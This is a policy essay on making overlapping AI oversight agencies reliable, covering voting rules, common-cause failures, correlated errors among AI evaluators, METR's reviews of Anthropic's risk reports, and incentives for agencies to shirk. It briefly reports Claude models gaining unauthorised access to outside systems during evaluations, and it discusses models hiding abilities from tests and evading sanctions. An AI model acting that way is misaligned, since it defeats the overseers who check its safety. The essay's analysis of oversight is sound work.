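The two-of-three rule uses the formula behind von Neumann's voting machines. If each agency errs with probability *p*, exactly two of them err with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and all three err with probability *p*³. The rule therefore errs with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which gives 2.8% for misses and 0.7% for false alarms. It is the only one of the three rules that produces both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single agency.

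The percentages can mislead, because there are probably far more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of a thousand models are dangerous. If any one agency may block a model, the three agencies catch nearly all 20 but also block about 140 safe models, so seven out of eight blocks are mistakes. Developers and politicians would soon learn to dismiss the agencies' blocks. Under the two-of-three rule, the agencies block about 19 dangerous models and seven safe ones.

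Whether the extra false alarms are worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In this example, changing from two-of-three to any-one-may-block prevents about half a miss and adds about 133 false alarms, so the change is worthwhile if a miss does at least 250 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true for a two-week halt, since a false alarm only delays a product and a miss could contribute to an epidemic. It is much harder to believe for a permanent ban, because each false alarm would destroy a useful product and perhaps the company that made it.

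A sensible arrangement would therefore require more agreement for orders that are harder to undo. Any one agency could impose a short halt, two could extend it or order a withdrawal, and a permanent ban would need all three. Requiring unanimity would leave more than a quarter of the dangerous models without a permanent ban, but this is tolerable if two agencies can keep those models under restriction. Without that power, requiring unanimity would be reckless when the danger is serious.

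The short halt lowers the final miss rate only if it leads to new tests or gives the developer time to fix the fault. If two agencies passed a dangerous model before the halt and vote again on the same evidence, they will release it two weeks later. The final miss rate will still be 2.8%, even though any one agency could stop the model at first.

Majority voting also does worse than a single agency once each agency misses more than half of the dangerous models. If dangerous models recognised tests well enough to fool each agency 60% of the time, two-of-three voting would miss 65% of them. Letting any one agency block a model would reduce misses to 22%. Weaker tests therefore strengthen the case for acting on a single warning, at least temporarily.

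The office that counts the votes can also make mistakes, just as von Neumann assumed that the part comparing the three answers could fail. By the same mathematics, if each agency misses 10% of dangerous models, two-of-three voting is no better than a single agency when the office reports the wrong result about 8% of the time. Even with only three votes to count, a busy secretariat could easily lose a report or record an abstention as approval.

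All of these figures, from the brake circuits to the voting rules, assume that failures are independent. If all three agencies ran the same test and always made the same mistakes, they would miss 10% of dangerous models under any rule, just as one agency would. The figures also assume that each agency works as hard as it would alone, but an agency may do less if it expects the others to catch its mistakes. Finally, they treat an agency's error rate as fixed. Von Neumann called the corresponding assumption about machine parts unrealistic, since a part's chance of failing can vary with its input and over time. The 0.1% is therefore best read as what three agencies could achieve under ideal conditions, and a government should not promise it to the public.

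### A field test on buses and trains

In *Parallel Systems* (1985), Bendor tested Landau's thesis by studying urban transport in three US metropolitan areas. He expected overlapping services to be more reliable and competing planners to search harder for good designs. An earlier version of the results appeared in the fourth volume of *Redundancy in Public Transit*.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a separate rail agency served some of the same journeys. Two long strikes stopped the buses, and the railway had mechanical trouble and labour disputes of its own. Because the agencies were almost completely independent, a failure at one did not impair the other, and the two together were more reliable than either alone, as the formula predicts.

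In Washington, D.C., by contrast, one agency ran both buses and trains. The system was more reliable than Bendor had expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. But managers concentrated on finishing the railway and neglected the old bus system for several years. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself had saved money, although removing bus routes that ran beside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

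In Minneapolis–St. Paul, two regional agencies with overlapping planning roles promoted rival transport designs, which drew public attention to the basic choices and gave the state legislature time to consider them. Nobody had proposed the eventual plan at the start. The rivalry also became too personal, and Bendor recommended formal rules of due process for such contests. Governments could similarly ask two institutes to design tests for AI models separately and defend them in public.

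Bendor concluded that officials had more faith in single, streamlined agencies than the evidence justified. That is a fair reading of the three cases, but they cannot show how much reliability a second agency adds. San Francisco and Washington differed in much more than the number of agencies, and Washington's cautious engineering shows that good design can partly substitute for a backup. The third volume of *Redundancy in Public Transit* traces the Bay Area's overlap to the regional politics of the 1940s and 1950s, which produced a bus district inside the territory of a larger rail district. The overlap was therefore not a designed experiment. The research was also not entirely independent of the theory it examined, since Landau was an author of the first volume (Landau, Chisholm and Webber, 1980).

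Redundancy is also unusually easy to achieve in transport. Passengers notice at once when a train fails to arrive, and they can take the bus without anybody's permission, whereas a dangerous AI model that passes its tests looks the same as a safe one, and a second agency may not be allowed to examine it. A commuter service also has no real equivalent of a false alarm. Bendor's evidence therefore supports Landau's original claim about breakdowns much better than it supports any particular voting rule.

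How much a backup helps depends on its size, as later events in the Bay Area show. After an earthquake closed the Bay Bridge in 1989, many commuters switched to the railway's tunnel under the bay, which had plenty of unused capacity, according to ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake*. When rail workers went on strike in 2013, the railway had been carrying almost 400,000 people a day, and nothing else could carry that many. Gabriel Metcalf, who ran a local planning organisation, told the broadcaster KQED that most of those passengers had probably stayed at home.

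The planning site Planetizen reported that the bus agency also faced a possible strike that year. If each agency were on strike one day in a hundred, independently of the other, both would be on strike on the same day about once in 27 years. A shared grievance, or contracts that expired in the same summer, would make a simultaneous strike much more likely.

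## Making sure the overseers do not fail together

Simultaneous strikes over a shared grievance are an example of a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail at once for the same reason. The formula *p*ⁿ does not account for shared causes, but a model from nuclear engineering does so with one extra parameter.

The engineer Karl Fleming devised the beta-factor model in the 1970s for reactor backup systems. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of *n* overseers fails with probability *p*, the probability that all of them fail is approximately β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

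Suppose each overseer fails 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause that disables every overseer at once. All of them then fail together 1% of the time from that cause, and each also fails independently 9% of the time. Two overseers fail together about 1.8% of the time (1% plus 0.09²), compared with 1% if all failures were independent. Three fail together about 1.1% of the time (1% plus 0.09³), compared with 0.1%.

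| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two overseers both fail | Three all fail | Four all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One in a hundred | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| One in ten | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| Half | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

When one failure in ten has a common cause, adding a third overseer cuts joint failures by about two-fifths, compared with nine-tenths if all failures were independent. A fourth does almost nothing, because adding overseers cannot reduce the 1% chance that a common cause makes them all fail together. A government with two agencies can therefore gain as much by reducing the share of failures with a common cause (β) from one in ten to one in a hundred as by founding a third agency. Giving one of the two its own budget or right of access might achieve this, and is likely to be cheaper.

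Engineers estimate β from records of how often similar pumps or generators have failed together. Nobody has such records for AI overseers, since the first government testing institutes date only from 2023, so any value of β for them is a judgement. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every overseer, but in practice it may disable only two agencies out of three. The model is mainly useful here for showing which improvement is worth funding.

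### Programs written apart that failed together

Overseers who never talk to each other can still fail together. Some designers of safety-critical software wanted several teams to write the same program separately, so that a computer could run all the versions and take the majority answer, much as von Neumann had proposed for machines. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently.

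Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without cooperating. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as if their failures had been independent. The students had not copied from each other. Some had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem.

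Supporters of the method objected that the students had worked under looser rules than a professional project would impose. The looser rules may have raised the number of shared errors, but they do not explain why the errors clustered on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson claimed that nobody can calculate the benefit of voting by assuming independence, not that voting was useless.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had worked out the underlying mathematics a year earlier. Failures cluster whenever some cases are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that nine in ten dangerous AI models are easy to catch, so that each testing agency misses only 2% of them, and that the rest hide their abilities so well that each agency misses 82% of them. Each agency then misses 10% of dangerous models overall. But two agencies both miss 6.8%, and three all miss 5.5%, even though no single event disrupts them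 all and their staff have never met.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that the same reasoning can work in a designer's favour if the agencies find different cases hard. Suppose each agency misses 82% of the models in one tenth of the cases, a different tenth for each agency, and 2% of the rest. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss only about 0.4%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. So it is worth choosing a second tester whose blind spots differ from the first's. If the Testing Office puts questions to a model and watches its answers, the Cyber Agency would do better to study the model's internal workings, or records of what it has done in ordinary use, than to write more questions.

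### Fukushima and institutional strength in depth

In March 2011, a tsunami disabled all but one of the emergency diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The tsunami was a common cause of failure in the usual engineering sense. The institutions around the plant had also failed together, but more slowly.

*Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (INSAG-27), a 2017 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), examined that institutional failure. Japan had an advanced nuclear industry and an experienced regulator, and in 2007 an IAEA mission of foreign experts had reviewed the country's nuclear regulation. Deficiencies in the regulatory system remained after the mission, and none of these safeguards prevented the accident. INSAG-27 attributes this to a belief that Japanese plants were already safe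 enough, which discouraged people in every organisation from challenging the design.

One common cause of failure was a belief, which no organisation chart would show. A more visible one was that the regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

The group's remedy is *institutional strength in depth*. It adapts defence in depth, the engineering practice of placing several independent barriers between a reactor's fuel and the public. It covers three sub-systems: the industry, the regulator, and stakeholders such as parliament, the press, workers and neighbours. The industry's four layers are, in order, the plant's operator, the rest of the country's nuclear industry, reviewers from the industry's world association, and reviewers from outside the industry, such as the IAEA's. The regulator should have similar layers. There are also checks within layers. An operator, for instance,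 needs a safety unit outside the chain of command that runs the plant, with its own line to the chief executive.

The stakeholders have the least expertise, and the group accepts that most of the public cannot judge a reactor design. It values stakeholders because operators and regulators who have to explain themselves in public have a reason to re-examine their beliefs. Stakeholders can also press for change through politics if both the industry and the regulator neglect their duties.

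This is the closest existing model for a system of AI oversight, but it rests on expert judgement, and the group offers no evidence that countries with stronger sub-systems have fewer accidents. The model also leaves the three sub-systems with a common cause of failure, because the government writes the laws for all of them and is responsible for the whole. The group can only urge governments not to undermine the regulator. In AI, the parliaments and journalists in the third sub-system also cannot challenge a testing framework that the government keeps secret.

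The group also warns that peer reviewers may not seem independent if they come from the industry or from other regulators, and that they may keep some findings private so that everyone can speak candidly. Both problems also arise when outsiders review an AI company.

### A backup that ran out unnoticed

A system can also lose its backups without a shared cause. The ecologist Terry Hughes described an example in a 1994 article in *Science*. On Jamaica's coral reefs, grazing fish and a long-spined sea urchin both kept seaweed from smothering the coral. By the late 1960s, fishing had cut the total mass of fish on some reefs by up to 80%. The reefs still looked healthy because the urchins, with fewer competitors and predators, were abundant and ate the seaweed instead. Even Hurricane Allen, which broke up much of the coral in 1980, did not expose the loss, because young corals began to grow back.

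In 1983 a disease killed about 99% of Jamaica's urchins. Too few fish remained to eat the seaweed in their place, and it spread across the reefs. Coral cover fell from more than half of the seabed in the late 1970s to less than 5% by the early 1990s.

Ecologists use the term *response diversity* for differences in how species that do the same job react to the same disturbance. Thomas Elmqvist and colleagues argued in 2003 that response diversity is what makes functional redundancy valuable. Jamaica's reefs had it at first. The urchin disease did not affect fish, and people who caught fish left the urchins alone. The two grazers had no common cause of failure, so calculating β would have been reassuring. But once fishing had depleted the fish, the urchins had no backup, and the reef's appearance did not reveal this.

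An oversight system can lose its backup in the same way. Suppose the Cyber Agency's testers gradually leave for better-paid jobs while the Testing Office keeps testing all twelve of the year's new models. Every model is still tested, so ministers would not learn of the loss until the Office closed. Counting completed tests therefore cannot show whether a backup exists. Somebody has to record how many models each agency could test this month if the other one stopped.

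### What AI overseers have in common

The NSA and CAISI can both test closed models for hacking ability. They belong to different departments and have different traditions, but both answer to the same president, who could stop or redirect their work on the same day. California's government answers to different voters, so its disclosure law could survive a change in federal policy, but the state does not test models.

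Shared funding is a second link between overseers. Congress funds both agencies, so a lapse in funding, such as the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025, affects both at once, although defence agencies usually keep more of their staff at work. Private evaluators may share a donor, and auditors hired by the company they examine depend on it for money.

Loss of access is the shared cause of failure that affects the most overseers, because the British AI Security Institute and private evaluators generally depend on developers' consent, just as the NSA and CAISI do. Adding the British institute to the two American bodies lowers β, because it answers to a different government and draws on a different budget. But all three would still fail together if a developer decided not to show its next model to anyone.

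Overseers can also fail together if they share tests or test suppliers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems, all during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. If several governments bought their tests from one such partner, a single mistake could spoil all their results.

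### AI models as evaluators

Overseers increasingly use AI models to read transcripts, grade answers and search for misconduct, because there is far too much material for people to review. Measurements so far suggest that three models from three companies cannot act as three independent reviewers.

Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same family were especially alike, but one pair from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also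 had more closely correlated errors.

Given that last finding, buying better evaluators may not reduce the violations that both miss. Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of violations, and a tenth of their misses have a common cause while the rest are independent. Both will miss the same 1.8% of violations. If an agency replaces them with two models that each miss only 5%, but two-fifths of those misses have a common cause, both will miss the same 2.1%. These figures are invented, and a real upgrade might well help, but the agency has to measure the pair as well as each model.

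Later work suggests that extra models can add little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, a standard formula gives the average of their forecasts the same accuracy as the average from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand would be equivalent to only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent people, and a large crowd of them approaches five.

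Shared errors also weaken majority votes. In a test of fifteen models on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If fifteen models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. The actual majority was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors are not the whole explanation, because a vote that counts weak models equally can be less accurate than a strong model even without them. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so an agency that uses several AI evaluators should have a person review cases where one of them dissents, instead of letting the others outvote it.

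All three experiments used questions with known answers. Spotting a model that is hiding its intentions is a different task, but there is reason to fear that correlations would be at least as high. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. An evaluator from the same family as the model under review may also share the flaw it is supposed to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risks from Claude. This may catch careless reasoning, but it should count for very little as an independent opinion.

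### What METR added to Anthropic's own assessment

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments, and these reviews show what a second reviewer contributes. In its August report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. METR published its view of that judgement in October.

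In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

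Both verdicts are "low risk", but the reasons behind them matter more than their agreement. An assurance based on good safeguards might hold for the next model, whereas one based on the model's weakness stops holding as models improve. A government that read only the verdicts would miss this difference.

The reviewers could also read the internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a correction that no outside reader could have made.

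The review also depended on Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they would have missed any incident that Anthropic's staff had missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, when a company can veto a review and none appears, the public cannot tell whether the company suppressed one or nobody wrote one.

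In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real computer systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's involvement therefore exposed an error before METR had read the transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. But it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged, so a blind spot shared by the Claude models could have caused the larger search to miss incidents too.

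METR's other work for Anthropic shows that removing one shared cause of failure can leave another in place. METR was not paid for its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities (METR, 2026), so it had no fee to lose. But most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

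By November METR had much more access. The August report had also assessed the danger that AI would speed up AI research faster than anyone could manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

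METR got greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered. Brinsa notes that METR controlled its conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. The arrangement produced a well-informed second reviewer but made a third almost impossible, because nobody else can check METR's reasoning without the redacted evidence. A government could fix this by letting its own testers see the unredacted evidence under a duty of secrecy.

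When METR (2026) earlier reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research, it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. METR's willingness to disagree is good evidence that a reviewer can keep independent judgement while depending on the other party for facts. The remaining danger is therefore mostly that reviewers will lack information, which more honest reviewers cannot fix.

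### When the overseers no longer understand the system

Human overseers with separate budgets, superiors and sources of information would still all share the limits of what people can understand. Rost argues that checks which now fail separately will fail together once an AI system's abilities far exceed those of its overseers.

The political scientist Mark Bovens distinguished three parts of accountability. An institution should be open about what it does, have to justify its decisions to somebody, and face consequences if it performs badly. In existing institutions these parts work as independent checks. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and decline to reappoint them. If an AI system held some power of government and reasoned in ways that no human could follow, all three checks would weaken together, because each needs overseers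 who can evaluate the system for themselves. Publishing its reasoning or questioning it would not help, because nobody could assess what it said. Legislators could not tell when it deserved a sanction, and it might be able to evade one.

In terms of the beta-factor model, Rost claims that β rises towards one as the gap in ability widens. If that is right, a government could double the number of its overseers and gain almost nothing.

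Part of this is true by definition. Rost calls the gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the usual checks, so the checks must fail beyond that point. Rost answers a different charge of circularity, that standards drawn from democratic theory were bound to condemn a superhuman ruler, by replying that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This is fair, but it does not show that overseers would lose their ability all at once. They might lose it piece by piece, since someone who cannot follow a model's mathematics can still notice that it has broken into another company's computers.

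Some checks also need much less understanding than others. An official can cut off a system's internet connection, limit its computing power or let its permit expire without understanding its reasoning. Rost accepts that sanctions are the most tractable of the three parts of accountability, but objects that a sufficiently capable system might get around them. This objection is serious for superhuman systems but weaker for the systems that governments oversee today, where such limits can keep working after explanations and interviews have stopped being informative.

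Rost's idea of having several AI systems check one another would replace the missing human understanding, but the evidence on correlated errors counts against relying on it. If more accurate models make more similar mistakes, the systems capable enough to check a superhuman AI may be the most likely to share its errors. Giving them different objectives, as Rost suggests, would not necessarily help, since they could still make the same factual errors.

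The argument has some force even for models well short of superintelligence. METR judged Anthropic's models safe mainly because their capabilities were limited. When a more capable model arrives, all overseers who rely on that reason will lose it at once, whoever employs them. This common cause of failure is unrelated to money or politics, and preparing for it requires at least one safeguard that does not depend on the model being weak or on anyone understanding it.

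### A checklist for independence

A designer can ask these questions about any two bodies that are supposed to back each other up. Each "no" means there is a shared cause that could make both fail.

- **Superiors.** If one minister or president wanted to stop both bodies, would somebody else's agreement be necessary?
- **Money.** Could one of them work for a year if the other's main funder stopped paying?
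- **Access.** Can at least one of them examine a model when the developer refuses?
- **Information.** Does the second body have some evidence that the first did not select, such as raw logs, reports from whistleblowers or its own tests?
- **Methods.** When both examine the same set of models with known faults, do they miss different ones?
- **Suppliers.** Do they use different contractors, test questions and computing platforms?
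- **AI evaluators.** If both use AI models to review evidence, has somebody measured how often those models make the same mistake, and does a person examine the cases where they disagree?
- **Publication.** Can each body publish its conclusions, and the fact that something is missing, without the permission of the company or agency under review?
- **Beliefs.** Does either body give somebody the job of arguing that the system is less safe than everyone assumes?
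- **Spare capacity.** Has somebody checked recently how much of the other's work each could take on today?
- **Understanding.** Would at least one safeguard still work if nobody could explain what the model was doing?

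## How overlapping overseers change each other's behaviour

Two overseers could pass every item on that checklist and still protect the public less well than one. Unlike a brake circuit in a car, a testing agency knows when a second agency examines the same models, and it may act differently as a result. The minister who funds both agencies and the company that built the models also know, and they may change their behaviour too.

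### More guards, less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could make the plants less secure.

An extra component can add a new way for the whole system to fail. Each engine added to an airliner makes it less likely that all the engines will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the attackers. This danger differs from the common causes of failure in nuclear engineers' models, which only limit the benefit of a backup. In AI oversight, every agency that holds a copy of an unreleased model's weights is another place from which a spy could steal them. If the risk of theft is 1% a year at each agency, three agencies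 bring the total risk to almost 3%.

Sagan's second reason is shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect somebody else to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which they take more risks because the system seems safer. NASA managers tolerated O-ring erosion on earlier shuttle flights partly because each joint had a second ring, but the cold stiffened both rings on the morning of Challenger's launch.

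In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect each other's performance but showed that much depends on the size of the effect. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and every additional guard lowers the effectiveness of each by 15 percentage points, so with six guards nobody makes any effort. Bunn instead had every additional guard lower the effectiveness of each by a percentage of its current level. The table gives the probability that at least one guard does the job, if they act independently.

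| Number of guards | Each addition takes 15 points off everyone | Each addition cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts everyone's effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps under all three assumptions, and the results diverge only when more guards are added. Bunn thought Sagan's version the least plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, so experienced people evidently do not expect effort to collapse once there are more than a handful of guards. However, the size of these forces is evidence of what managers believe rather than of how guards perform.

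Bunn also pointed out that adding guards can make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a force that expected to win would be more likely to fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for every critical task, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. But expanding too quickly can lead to tired staff, shorter training and weaker background checks. Interviews with guards suggested that this had happened at some plants after 2001. A government that doubled its number of AI testers within a few months would face the same problem.

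There was no public data on which curve was right. Bunn recommended collecting it through exercises with mock attackers, but guards know when an exercise is under way and are least likely to shirk then.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. The simulated facilities need ten guards but start with eight, and managers keep hiring until security seems adequate. If the managers' capacity to supervise guards stays fixed, attackers infiltrate the growing force, security falls, and the managers hire even more. Neither shirking nor overcompensation makes the system backfire on its own, but both make infiltration more damaging. Shirking wastes effort, and managers make up for it by hiring more people, which worsens infiltration. Overcompensation leads managers to keep adding risky facilities, until the guards have no margin left when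 infiltration starts.

The simulation supports two of Sagan's hypotheses and suggests a smaller role for the third. Its result on shirking depends on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, however large the force becomes. Even with that limit, twelve guards where ten would do are each only 70% effective, so together they are equivalent to 8.4 fully effective guards. Expanding supervision along with the guard force solved this problem in the simulation. For AI testers, that would mean paying for security staff and background checks whenever a new agency gets access to models, or having the agency's testers work on the developer's premises so that no new copy of the weights exists.

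Governments can prevent overcompensation by fixing the standard of review before adding a reviewer. Suppose two agencies each independently miss 10% of dangerous models, so that together they miss 1%. If the government then halves the review period because there are two agencies, and each misses 30%, together they miss 9%. The government has traded nearly all of the extra safety for faster releases. It may reasonably want faster releases, but it should make that choice openly. One drawback of a fixed review period is that agencies couldn't shorten reviews when better tests save time.

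### Can organisations make redundancy work?

Sagan was taking a side in an older dispute. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Safety devices add to the complexity. In 1966, metal plating added to a reactor near Detroit for safety came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

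Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous technologies with very few accidents. They attributed the low accident rate to constant training, a willingness to let junior staff act in an emergency, and redundancy. Several people on a carrier watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can stop flight operations.

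Both sides can point to real cases, and it is hard to imagine an accident record that would refute either. The conditions on a carrier are more useful to a designer than a verdict on which side is right. The people watching a landing stay attentive largely because they can see one another, practise together every day and learn within seconds whether they were right. Two AI testing agencies lack most of these conditions. They may never meet, and neither may find out for months that a model it passed was dangerous. They do have more time to correct a mistake than Perrow's reactor operators had, because a review before release lasts days or weeks. An agency responding to AI agents that have already broken into other computers has much less time.

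### When each agency relies on the other

Suppose the Testing Office, working alone, misses 10% of dangerous models. The Cyber Agency then starts testing the same models, and both relax until each misses 35%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12.3%, so the country is slightly less safe despite paying for a second agency.

The break-even miss rate is the square root of 10%, or about 32%. If both agencies stay below that rate, two are better than one. For three agencies, the break-even rate is the cube root, about 46%. But if the Office still misses only 10%, the pair cannot do worse than the Office did alone, however little effort the Agency makes. Even if the Agency misses 90%, the joint miss rate is 9%. The designer's main task is therefore to keep at least one agency working as hard as it would alone.

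Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out how far the members of a team would relax. Each of *n* monitors chooses its own probability *p* of missing a fault. Vigilance is costly, and if everyone misses a fault, everyone suffers the same punishment *B*. When *q* is the probability that a fault exists, each monitor increases its effort until

*q* × *B* × *p*ⁿ⁻¹ = the cost of slightly more vigilance.

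The term *p*ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the other monitors miss the fault, the only case in which a monitor's own effort makes a difference. With one colleague who misses 10% of faults, a monitor's extra effort is worth a tenth of what it would be worth if they worked alone. Adding a monitor therefore makes each member of the team less careful.

Whether the team as a whole gets worse depends on how steeply the effort required rises as monitors miss less. Suppose that halving the miss rate doubles the effort needed to remove another percentage point. Two monitors who would each miss 10% alone then relax until each misses about 32%. Together they still miss about 10%, so adding the second achieves nothing. If halving the miss rate quadruples that effort, each monitor relaxes only to about 22%, because relaxing even a little saves a lot of effort, and together they miss 4.6%. Both combined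 rates are worse than the 1% they would miss if they worked independently and stayed as careful as they would be alone.

The formula also implies a remedy, which is to hold each agency responsible for its own misses, whether or not the other catches them. The term *p*ⁿ⁻¹ then drops out of the equation, and each agency works as hard as it would alone. In practice, the agencies would complete separate reports before seeing each other's results, and would be scored separately. Psychological research also supports this approach. *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993) traces slacking to three beliefs: that contributing has no value, that one's own contribution will not affect the outcome, or that contributing is too burdensome. Separate scores address the second belief, but they don't help an agency that has too few staff.

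Separate scores also cannot include misses that nobody discovers, and a danger that both agencies miss may stay hidden until it does harm. The scores would therefore have to be based partly on how each agency handles models with known faults, which an outsider has mixed in with the real ones without telling the agencies.

A simpler remedy is to name one agency as primarily responsible. A law could make the Testing Office answer for every missed danger, even when the Cyber Agency has tested the same model. This keeps one agency careful, which is enough to prevent a net loss. However, it gives the Cyber Agency less reason to be careful, and an agency that has never been responsible for a result may be a poor substitute if the Testing Office closes. Giving each agency primary responsibility for some of the models would keep both practised at the job.

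### Why a minister might want two agencies

In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, the political scientist Michael Ting (2003) models how a principal, such as a minister or a legislature, decides how many agents should handle one task. The agents have their own views about policy, which may oppose the principal's, and they choose what policy to pursue or how much effort to put in.

Adding agents can help a principal whose aims the agents do not share. A minister who wants strict tests, but whose agencies would all rather please developers, has good reason to assign the job to two of them. A second agency helps less if even one of them wants roughly what the minister wants. That agency would do much of the job without pressure, but once another agency shares the job, each can leave the work to the other. Several agencies may then achieve less than one, so adding an indifferent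 agency to a committed one is risky unless each is accountable for its own results.

Ting also found that a second agent can be unnecessary if the principal can take the job away from the first, because the threat of losing it may be enough to discipline the first agent. This complicates proposals to establish testing institutes by statute, since a statute also weakens a threat that might keep a lazy institute working. The harder an institute is to abolish, therefore, the more it needs a second agency to be compared with. However, the model measures success by the principal's goals. If the minister wants lax tests, an arrangement that helps the minister get them does not help the public.

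### Bank examiners who took turns

The best measurements of overlapping overseers come from American banking. A 1994 law led federal and state examiners to take turns examining state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule was fixed, a bank in trouble could not choose the more lenient examiner. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this schedule to compare the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks under the same rules.

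Federal examiners were much tougher than state examiners, issuing 62% of the downgrades between 1996 and 2010. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. As the two alternated, a bank's rating on average worsened under federal examiners and improved under state ones.

The banks responded to the schedule too. They reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits under federal examiners. Some of these figures began to change in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as "window-dressing". A developer that knew which agency would examine its next model could prepare in the same way.

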